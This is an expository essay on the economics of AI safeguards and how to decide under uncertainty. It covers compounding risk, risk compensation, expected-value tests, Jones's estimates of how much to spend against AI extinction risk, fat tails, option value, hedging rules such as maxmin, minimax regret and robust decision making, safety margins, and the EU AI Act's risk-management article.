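A low yearly risk can add up to near-certain failure, but only if it persists. The safeguards in the invented example leave 0.03 harmful events a year, and if that rate continued for a century, the chance of at least one would be about 95%. But if the chance of failure starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 14%. Bottlenecks are a reason to think the risk will stop falling at some point. If it stopped falling at 0.01% a year, the chance of a failure within 3,000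 years would be about 36%, which is still alarming.

Safeguards may prevent a failure rather than only delay it, so the lower chance of failure has to be weighed against the greater harm if one occurs. Suppose that without safeguards a failure that kills 10,000 people is certain, and that with safeguards any failure would kill 500,000. If the safeguards reduce the chance of failure to 1%, expected deaths fall to 5,000. If they reduce it only to 10%, expected deaths rise to 50,000. Because these safeguards make a failure 50 times deadlier, they reduce expected deaths only if they also make it more than 50 times less likely.

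The definition of failure matters too. Over a long enough period, an AI accident that kills 10,000 people is quite plausible, but almost everyone would survive it and could change course. Extinction would leave nobody to change course, but it is much less certain, and the harm could hardly get worse afterwards. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne acknowledge in a footnote that if harm has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. From then on, a safeguard that delays the catastrophe gives people extra years of life without making the catastrophe worse. They suggest there may be no maximum, since an AI could torture people instead of killing them. The argument for withholding safeguards from the most powerful systems depends heavily on such outcomes.

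### Whether small failures teach anything

*AI Survival Stories* describes how a working safeguard might deprive humanity of a useful warning. In its example, an AI system that could destroy a small city exists in 2030, but a safeguard stops it. Because nothing happens, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the old safeguard and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research.

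Accidents have sometimes had this effect. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made nuclear reactors harder to build in the United States even though it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and no general ban has followed. The number of deaths is evidently a poor guide to how people will react. Cappelen and colleagues say they want people to make use of accidents that happen, but don't support causing them.

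The public may learn of the danger without any harm occurring. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow that a near-accident could be enough to bring about a ban. A developer can also publish the dangerous attempts that its safeguards blocked, which gives the public more warning than if the safeguards worked silently.

The response to a warning can also backfire. Grossi describes a scenario in which an accident leads to a ban and the loss of funding for AI research, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. The methods for overseeing it would then be out of date. He sees a parallel in nuclear power, where accidents arguably slowed the development of safer reactors and left older ones in use.

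In the comments on a LessWrong post, *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, one reader objects that the climbing analogy doesn't fit a pause well, though a pause is the main safety measure people argue for. Unlike chalk, which helps a climber continue, a pause stops the climb. The comparison premise therefore depends on how developers respond to particular measures. If they would build more powerful systems at the same pace with or without a safeguard, refusing it would only make failure more likely at each stage.

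### Risk compensation

Developers might build or release more dangerous systems because they feel that safeguards allow it. Economists call this risk compensation, where people with better protection expose themselves to more danger. It can happen even when safeguards aren't certain to fail and the potential harm is limited. It can cancel some or all of a safeguard's benefit, or leave the danger greater than it would be without the safeguard.

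Philip Trammell, an economist, sets out a simple model in *Notes on risk compensation*. A company chooses how capable a system to deploy. More capability brings more benefit if all goes well, but also makes a catastrophe more likely. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is

*e^(−C/S)*

where *C* is capability, measured by the benefit it brings the company, and *S* is the amount of safety work that others have done. Suppose the company values life without AI at 1 unit and a catastrophe at 0. It then chooses *C* to make *(1 + C) × e^(−C/S)* as large as possible, and the best choice is *S* − 1 once *S* is above 1. The last column below shows what happens if capability can't go above 3.

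| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Same, if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

If a company does only the minimum safety work, its system is too dangerous to deploy, so it causes no harm. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, and the risk rises even though the company has made no mistake by its own standards. The risk falls again only when the company has little more to gain from extra capability. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, few people would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot.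 Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI.

The research group Modeling Cooperation, in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competing companies respond to a safety breakthrough by deploying riskier systems, which can wipe out the breakthrough's whole benefit. In the model, safety work helps most when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they can't respond by pushing it further. A breakthrough can also raise the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

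In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argues that company leaders will hold back a system only because of dangers they understand. Solving a well-understood problem may therefore bring deployment forward while obscure ones remain. He recommends making the obscure problems easier to understand. One commenter was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid a plainly good change because others will respond badly, since the same reasoning could be used against almost any improvement.

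Evidence from other fields suggests that people sometimes respond to protection by taking more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea well known with a 1975 study, which concluded that more dangerous driving had offset American car safety standards. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, says that later research proved his results wrong. Trammell reports stronger evidence from NASCAR, the American car-racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

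*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes an experiment in which people wore an eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks where it couldn't protect them from anything. This is good evidence that protective equipment can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that helmets cause more injuries. A literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced cyclists' injuries, with limited evidence of negative effects. Some studies found that certain riders went faster with a helmet, and others found no change.

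Some of the best data on risk compensation come from male circumcision, which partly protects men against HIV. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* describes a pooled analysis of randomised trials and cohort studies that found no risk compensation for at least two years, though some other studies found possible signs of it. The trials may understate the effect, because the men also received intensive health education. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* reports that, in mathematical models, the programme loses little of its benefit if only circumcised men and their partners take more risks, but the benefit shrinks substantially if the whole adult population does. The equivalent for AI would be a well-protected system whose good record made people careless about systems with weaker safeguards.

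None of these studies shows how AI companies behave. A cyclist who takes more risks may break an arm, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so companies have less reason to hold back. Unlike most cyclists, they also face rivals, as racing drivers do. On the other hand, a regulator can watch a handful of companies more easily than millions of cyclists, and can forbid them to release more dangerous systems on the grounds that their safeguards have improved.

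How much riskier a developer's behaviour must become to cancel a safeguard's benefit depends on what would have happened without the safeguard. In the invented example, the three safeguards reduce the harm from 5 events a year to 0.03, so the developer's response would have to multiply the danger by about 170 to undo the benefit. If 5% of attempts bypass the safeguards, the harm falls only to 0.28 events a year, and an 18-fold increase would be enough. But if the developer would never have released the system without safeguards, releasing it with them raises the harm that people cause with its help from zero to 0.03 events a year, or 0.28 with the bypass, even if the developer changes nothing else.

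## The case for paying for safeguards that may not work

Even a safeguard that encourages nobody to take more risks may turn out not to work. Buying it can still make sense if the harm it might prevent is large enough. The usual test is to buy the safeguard if

*chance of catastrophe × chance that the safeguard works × share of the risk it removes if it works × harm > cost*

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion. A proposed safeguard has a 30% chance of working and would halve the risk if it did. On average, it would remove 15% of the expected harm, so it is worth paying up to $15 billion for it.

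The purchase has a 0.15% chance of preventing a catastrophe, or about 1 in 670, so the buyer will almost certainly get nothing for the money. People accept similarly long odds when they insure a house against fire.

The same arithmetic can favour a doubtful safeguard over a reliable one. In the example with 100 attempts a year, halving the number of attempts that bypass the safeguards prevented more harm than adding a fourth safeguard, which would prevent about 0.026 harmful events a year. A measure with only a 30% chance of halving bypasses would still prevent more, an average of 0.0375 events a year.

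The 30% is the weak point, because it is usually a guess, often made by people who want to build the safeguard. A buyer who picks the most promising of many proposals will also tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated. If the true figure is 3%, the safeguard is worth $1.5 billion, and a buyer who pays $10 billion wastes most of it. They may never find out, since the catastrophe probably won't happen with or without the safeguard.

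A trial can limit the waste, so a safeguard that is too doubtful to buy can still be well worth testing. Suppose the safeguard costs $20 billion and has a 30% chance of working, in which case it is worth $50 billion. Its average value is $15 billion, which is less than it costs. If a $1 billion trial could show reliably whether the safeguard works, the buyer would pay the $20 billion only if it does. The buyer would then have a 30% chance of gaining $30 billion, which makes the trial worth $9 billion on average before subtracting its cost.

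### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to the danger that AI kills everyone. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

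US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over a decade, that is more than 10% of income a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

Jones doesn't assume that it could. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years and then face a single chance of extinction. His formula for that chance is equivalent to

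*risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ*

where *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that spending can remove, *n* is total spending measured in years of GDP, and *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, *δ* is 1% and the other two are one half. Half a percentage point of risk therefore remains whatever anyone spends, and each year's worth of GDP halves the rest. The part that money can't remove makes spending less worthwhile, but not pointless.

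Jones then finds the level of spending at which a little more consumption and a little more safety are equally valuable.

| Assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
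| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

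These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. Even spending 1% of GDP a year fails a plain expected-value test in the baseline case, because it costs $8,500 per person over the ten years and removes risk worth about $3,350.

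The case for large spending still holds if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same $8,500 would remove risk worth nearly $17,000.

It also holds if the first safeguards bought are much better value than Jones assumes. In the invented case, $15 billion cuts the risk by 15% on average. In Jones's baseline, the same sum, about 0.05% of annual American GDP, would cut it by less than 0.02%. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, and the choice between them affects the result far more than whether a life is valued at $5 million or $15 million.

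*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on estimates near the bottom of the range among AI experts. That figure assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain. A safeguard that removed 15% of the risk on average would be worth very roughly 1.5% of consumption.

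### Why several catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Spending several per cent of GDP on one danger leaves people poorer, which changes how much preventing the next is worth. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two catastrophes, each of which would certainly halve future consumption. Preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each measure is justified on its own. But preventing both is worth only 60%, not 80%. Once society has paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth 33% of what is left and still costs 35%, so the best choice is to prevent only one.

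Each of the two catastrophes also makes preventing the other more valuable. If only one existed, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption instead of 40%. The second catastrophe would leave people poorer, so the loss from the first would hurt them more.

Choosing projects in order of value, starting with the most valuable, doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, preventing the worst of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing either of the other two is worth three eighths and costs a fifth. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the worst, and preventing all three would be better still. Yet the best plan is to prevent only the two smaller ones.

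Martin and Pindyck apply this to seven real dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change, though not AI. The values of preventing each danger alone add up to 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven together is worth only 34%. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent five and accept the risk of a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept the risk of bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They stress that the inputs are rough, and a list that changes this much with one parameter is a poor basis for deciding which dangers to ignore.

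They find that halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as eliminating it, which favours partial safeguards. By their formula, a moderately risk-averse society that would pay 40% of its consumption to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe would pay 25% to halve its probability.

A single $15 billion safeguard is too small to make the world noticeably poorer, so the simple test still works for it. But safeguards against the same danger affect each other's value even when they are cheap. If somebody has already bought the safeguard in the invented case, the expected harm falls to $85 billion, and a second one like it, with an independent chance of working, is worth $12.75 billion.

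### When the worst cases dominate the calculation

The invented case has a single level of harm, $10 trillion. A real catastrophe might be ten or a hundred times worse, with a lower probability. How much these extreme cases matter depends on how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows.

| Harm | Chance, if it falls tenfold each time | Expected harm | Chance, if it falls a hundredfold each time | Expected harm |
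|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1% | $100 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.1% | $100 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.01% | $100 billion | 0.0001% | $1 billion |

If the chance falls a hundredfold at each step, the total settles at about $111 billion, and the analyst can ignore anything worse. If it falls only tenfold, each further step adds $100 billion, and the total depends on where the analyst stops. Distributions whose extreme values remain fairly likely have "fat tails".

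Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that people should expect fat tails whenever they know little about a danger. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from limited data that contain few or no extreme events. If they allow for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks, they should consider extreme outcomes more likely than any single bell curve would suggest. More data improve estimates of ordinary outcomes much sooner than estimates of extreme ones.

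*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two probability distributions for global warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The thin-tailed distribution gives a 0.7% chance of at least 10°C and a 0.0045% chance of at least 20°C, while the fat-tailed one gives 4.1% and 1.7%. An analyst could easily find that both fit the evidence about moderate warming, even though their chances of at least 20°C differ nearly 400-fold.

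Weitzman combines fat tails with a standard assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. As outcomes get worse, the harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected benefit of preventing it is infinite. Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" means society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger even slightly.

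He doesn't recommend that. He makes the result finite by putting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they value civilisation at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is 1% of present consumption; at 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. But the answer depends heavily on this value, which nobody knows. In his less technical restatement (2011), he says we need to find out how fast the probability of a catastrophe declines relative to its impact. An AI risk simulation that stops at the experts' highest plausible value leaves out the cases that would show this.

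The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption counted as an infinite loss, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰. He finds this absurd, since societies do tolerate tiny chances of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive. Pindyck agrees that the loss should be very large but finite, and shows that the infinite result then disappears even if the tail is fat.

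Nordhaus also looked at falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the very worst were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss at the levels of risk aversion economists normally observe. This is only weak evidence about AI, because those countries could trade with others and get help from them, and no record of national recessions could include a collapse of the whole world.

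His more useful point is that a fat tail matters to a policy decision only if the decision changes the tail. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their size is irrelevant to how much people should spend on asteroid defense. Likewise, the estimated value of a filter that stops novices from making weapons shouldn't include preventing extinction by a misaligned AI system, however bad extinction would be. The estimate of the share of the risk a safeguard removes has to be right for the worst cases, not just on average.

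These arguments help answer the most common complaint about expected-value reasoning, that a tiny chance of vast harm can justify anything. With the harm fixed at $10 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe in the invented case would make the safeguard worth only $1,500. The problem arises when somebody can answer every cut in the probability by imagining a bigger harm. The numbers then no longer come from evidence, and it is just as easy to imagine a tiny chance that the safeguard itself causes the disaster.

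A 1% risk is large enough to take seriously. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists call anything up to 5% "extremely unlikely". The chances of having a car crash or dying in any given year fall within that range, and people routinely insure against both. Large spending can also be justified without counting trillions of future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do. They object that one prominent argument based on future people would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't adopt as policy.

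### Waiting for evidence

A developer may be able to wait for more evidence before releasing a system. The benefit of keeping that choice open, which economists call option value, depends on whether the evidence will arrive in time to change the decision.

Suppose a new AI system has a 1% chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 billion, and each year of delay costs $30 billion in lost benefits. Researchers are working on a test that would catch nine out of ten dangerous systems. Waiting for the test would save $90 billion on average, so it is worthwhile if the test will be ready in less than three years. If the test is ten years away, waiting would cost $300 billion, far more than it would save. If no new evidence is coming, a developer that waits a year will face the same choice after losing $30 billion.

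A reversible release can be better than either choice. Suppose the developer offers the system only to vetted customers on its own servers. This reduces the lost benefits to $10 billion a year and exposes people to a tenth of the danger. The developer could then justify waiting about eight years for the test. Releasing the weights gives up this option, because nobody can recall them. The limited release is reversible only if the developer would notice a problem in time and could withdraw a system that customers had come to rely on.

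Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay a safeguard. Pindyck points out that greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours acting early, but that money spent on insulation or new cars can't be recovered, which favours waiting. For AI, a usage limit is easy to lift if it proves unnecessary, while money spent on a purpose-built secure data centre is hard to recover. If evidence is likely soon, it is better to start with the usage limit. If the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself, waiting would not help, and a safeguard that passes the test is worth paying for now.

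A safeguard can also lead to deaths if it delays a useful AI system. If a safeguard with an expected benefit of $15 billion costs $5 billion but delays a medical AI system that would have saved 2,000 people, valuing each life at $10 million adds $20 billion to the cost. The total is then $25 billion, which exceeds the benefit.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises Jones's 2024 study of how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones found that the growth is worth the risk only if extra income stays valuable to people who are already rich, or if AI also greatly lengthens their lives. In the second case, people may reasonably accept quite large risks, because rejecting AI would also mean shorter lives. Growiec and Prettner set a much stricter limit: in their baseline, society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off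 chance of extinction is below 0.28%, even with growth of 30% a year.

These comparisons can make AI look better than it is if the only alternative considered is never having it. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends Jones's model, adds two options: pausing to work on safety, and growing without advanced AI. The second option weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If delaying new medicines by a year would lead to the deaths of 1 in 10,000 people, a one-year pause must cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.01 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses, counting only people alive today. It could do that if researchers use the year to make the system safer, but probably not if they only wait.

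## The case for hedging when probabilities cannot be trusted

The safeguard in the last example was worth $15 billion assuming a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the safeguard could be worth from $1.5 billion to $150 billion, and the calculation no longer helps a buyer much. People who distrust such figures can hedge instead, paying a known cost now to limit a loss whose probability they can't estimate.

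The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from past fires, but someone launching a new kind of business has no such record. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of bets that casts doubt on a common reply to Knight, that people must have some probability in mind because they can bet on anything.

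An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely than red, so no single probability for black fits both. In each case people are choosing the bet whose odds they know. Ellsberg thought these choices could be reasonable, since many people stick to them after someone explains the inconsistency.

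### Three options and two scenarios

Suppose a developer can release a system with no safeguard, release it with a partial safeguard, or halt the project. Halting loses $50 billion of benefits whatever happens. The partial safeguard costs $10 billion and halves the harm if the danger turns out to be severe. The invented losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Mild scenario | Severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
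| No safeguard | 0 | 100 |
| Partial safeguard | 10 | 60 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 |

If the severe scenario has probability *p*, the expected losses are *100p* with no safeguard, *10 + 50p* with the partial safeguard and 50 with a halt. The partial safeguard has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 20% and 80%. An optimist at 25% and a pessimist at 75% should therefore both choose the partial safeguard, and they don't need to settle whose estimate is right first.

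If experts' estimates run from 10% to 90%, the developer can keep the whole range, which decision theorists call a set of probabilities. The most modest way to use the set is to prefer one option to another only if its expected loss is lower at every probability in the set. With a range of 30% to 60%, the partial safeguard wins by this test. With 10% to 90%, the test doesn't rank any of the three options, but the developer still has to choose one.

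In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule that always gives an answer. The developer calculates each option's expected loss at every probability in the set and picks the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. The rule accounts for Ellsberg's bets. It ranks red above black because the chance of red is always one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds.

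| Range for the severe scenario | No safeguard, worst expected loss | Partial safeguard, worst expected loss | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 15 | 17.5 | 50 | No safeguard |
| 10% to 40% | 40 | 30 | 50 | Partial safeguard |
| 10% to 90% | 90 | 55 | 50 | Halt |

In this example only the top of the range matters, because no option does better in the severe scenario than in the mild one. A developer who thinks the chance of the severe scenario is between 10% and 90% acts like one who is sure it is 90%. One alarmed expert can therefore settle the decision by raising the top of the range. If the range includes every probability up to 100%, the rule becomes the older rule of minimising the worst possible loss. The options' worst losses are 100, 60 and 50, so the developer halts, which limits the loss to 50, even if nearly everyone thinks the severe scenario is far-fetched.

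### Minimising regret

Regret is the gap between the loss from the option someone chose and the smallest loss they could have had in the scenario that came about. The best result is 0 in the mild scenario and 50 in the severe one, which gives these regrets:

| | Mild scenario | Severe scenario | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Partial safeguard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
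| Halt | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A developer who follows the minimax regret rule, which minimises the greatest possible regret, chooses the partial safeguard. The rule needs no probabilities and, unlike the worst-loss rule, takes into account the benefits lost through caution.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies hedging to climate policy. It finds the best policy for each of 100 possible versions of the world, then calculates how much welfare each policy would lose in each version compared with that version's best policy. It chooses the policy whose largest loss is smallest. Allowing for doubt about the model in this way led to a policy with faster emissions cuts.

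*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses minimax regret to divide an AI developer's computing power between research, safety work and serving customers. The developer has to fix the shares before knowing how productive safety work is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, or how much it also makes models more capable. Regret is the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of catastrophe under the chosen shares and what it would have been under the best fixed shares. The method still depends on trusting a model, because the functions that describe the physical danger stay fixed throughout. It therefore hedges against ignorance about safety technology but not against a mistake in those functions.

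Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone offers the developer overpriced insurance that would leave it with a loss of 90 in the mild scenario and, after the payout, only 5 in the severe one. The smallest possible loss in the severe scenario falls from 50 to 5, so the greatest regrets become 95 for no safeguard, 55 for the partial safeguard, 50 for the halt and 90 for the insurance. The developer turns down the insurance but switches from the partial safeguard to the halt, which now has the lowest greatest regret. A lobbyist who understood the rule could get the result they wanted by adding options that nobody would choose.

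### How wrong the estimate could be

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and the worst result people are willing to accept. The analyst then assumes larger and larger errors in the estimate until an option could produce a result worse than that. An option's robustness is the largest error it can withstand before this happens, and the analyst chooses the most robust option.

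Suppose the developer's best estimate of the probability of the severe scenario is 30%, and it can accept an expected loss of up to 40. With no safeguard, the expected loss stays within that limit until the probability reaches 40%, so the estimate can be 10 percentage points too low. With the partial safeguard, it can be 30 points too low. Halting means a loss of 50 at any probability, so it never meets the limit. But if the developer could accept a loss of 55, halting would always meet the limit and would be the most robust choice. People therefore have to agree on how much loss they can accept, which may be easier than agreeing on a probability.

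The method is most useful for finding the weak point in an estimate. In the example with 100 attempts a year, the three safeguards left 0.03 harmful events a year, and a regulator might tolerate 0.1. All three failure probabilities could be almost 50% higher than estimated before the risk reached that limit. But the risk would also reach it if the safeguards performed exactly as estimated and just 1.4% of attempts bypassed them, so an assessor with a month to spare should use it to look for bypasses.

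An objection to info-gap analysis is that its search starts from a best estimate, which people already distrusted. If the estimate is 30% and the true probability is 85%, the error is 55 points, so knowing that an option remains acceptable under a 30-point error doesn't help much. The method suits someone who thinks their estimate is roughly right but doesn't know how far off it could be.

### Robust decision making

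In the early 1990s, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, analysts at the American research organisation RAND, began working on problems where forecasts were nearly useless, including climate change and the transition of Eastern Europe's communist societies. This work led to an approach called robust decision making. They call an action robust if it meets people's goals reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever happens.

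The partial safeguard is robust in this sense because its loss is within 10 of the best option's in both scenarios, though it is the best option in neither. The halt is robust in a different sense, because its loss is always 50. People who call a policy "robust" may mean either, and in this table the choice of policy depends on which they mean.

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes using computers to stress-test strategies over a huge number of plausible futures instead of trying to predict the right one. The analysts first agree with the decision makers on the goals, options and uncertainties. They run each option through the futures and look for what the failures have in common. Then they change the option, or add a plan for the conditions in which it fails, and test it again. The method has been used outside AI. For example, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016),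 in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied it to the mix of munitions the US military should plan for.

For the developer's choice, an analyst might vary how much of the severe harm the partial safeguard removes, which the table sets at half. With the other figures unchanged, the partial safeguard has a smaller greatest regret than either alternative as long as it removes more than 10% of that harm. Below 10%, its greatest regret is larger than that of either alternative. Red teams can try to check whether the safeguard meets this threshold. The developer could also release the system with the partial safeguard and commit beforehand to halting if certain warning signs appear, which Lempert and other users of the method call signposts.

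### Stress tests of AI policy

There is little sign that anyone has yet used the full method to make a decision about AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that it is widely used for climate and disaster risk but call such techniques largely untested for the most advanced AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that think tanks test their plans against tens of thousands of simulated futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and warned that think tanks that share one model may all miss the same danger, and that a signpost may appear too late to prepare if companies and governments keep the relevant facts secret.

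*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments choosing which emergency capabilities to build. Preparing for a broad set of AI scenarios would require far more capabilities than any government could afford. The paper suggests favouring those that are valuable in many futures, adding cheap protection against the most severe futures, and revisiting the choice when agreed signposts appear. It proposes this approach rather than reporting on a government that has used it.

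Governments do use a simpler, related method, which is to test a policy against a handful of written scenarios. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five, from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and safety measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", where misaligned systems pose severe risks. For the original set in 2023, officials defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted to reduce the remaining 13 to five. The 2026 report deliberately gives no likelihoods. Its foreword says that officials across government have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

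Other groups have run similar exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes a workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) reports on a series of RAND exercises that included a robot insurgency scenario. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) makes what amounts to a case for hedging. Based on games about competing AI developers, it suggests that governments consider whether they may need strict rules before there is scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm.

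Testing a policy against five scenarios can reveal that it works only if everything goes well, but five are too few to show that it is robust, because it may fail in a scenario that was not tested. Without some measure of loss, officials can find that an option does badly in "Take-Off" without learning whether another would do better. What happens in the games also depends partly on the rules their designers wrote.

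### Safety margins

An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes builds it to hold more, as a hedge against being wrong about the load or the steel. Similarly, an assessor adds a safety margin to a risk estimate by comparing the limit with a figure near the top of the plausible range instead of the middle.

With a limit of 0.1 harmful events a year, the invented system passes easily on its best estimate of 0.03. It barely passes at the upper end of the simulation's 90% range, which was almost exactly 0.1. If the assessor doubles all three stated probabilities, the estimate rises to 0.24 and the system fails. The developer would then have to cut the risk by nearly 60% before release, perhaps by adding another safeguard.

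Comparing the upper end of the range with the limit applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's idea of treating the worst estimate as if it were right. It also has the same drawback. If the true figure was 0.03, the developer has delayed a useful system or paid for a safeguard it didn't need.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a larger safety margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear rules take a related approach, allowing a one in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, but only one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths requires a hundredfold reduction in probability, so the rules tolerate fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

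A margin protects only against the errors its designer considered. When 5% of attempts bypassed all three safeguards, the risk was about 0.28 events a year, more than the 0.24 that came from doubling every failure probability. The range covered uncertainty about how well the safeguards worked, but not the possibility that some attempts would bypass them. An assessor can add a further margin for mistakes of this sort, but cannot calculate how big it should be.

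### What European rules require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to manage the risks. In the European Commission's consolidated text, they must do so until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those they can't eliminate. They must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. Article 9 covers only risks that better design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce.

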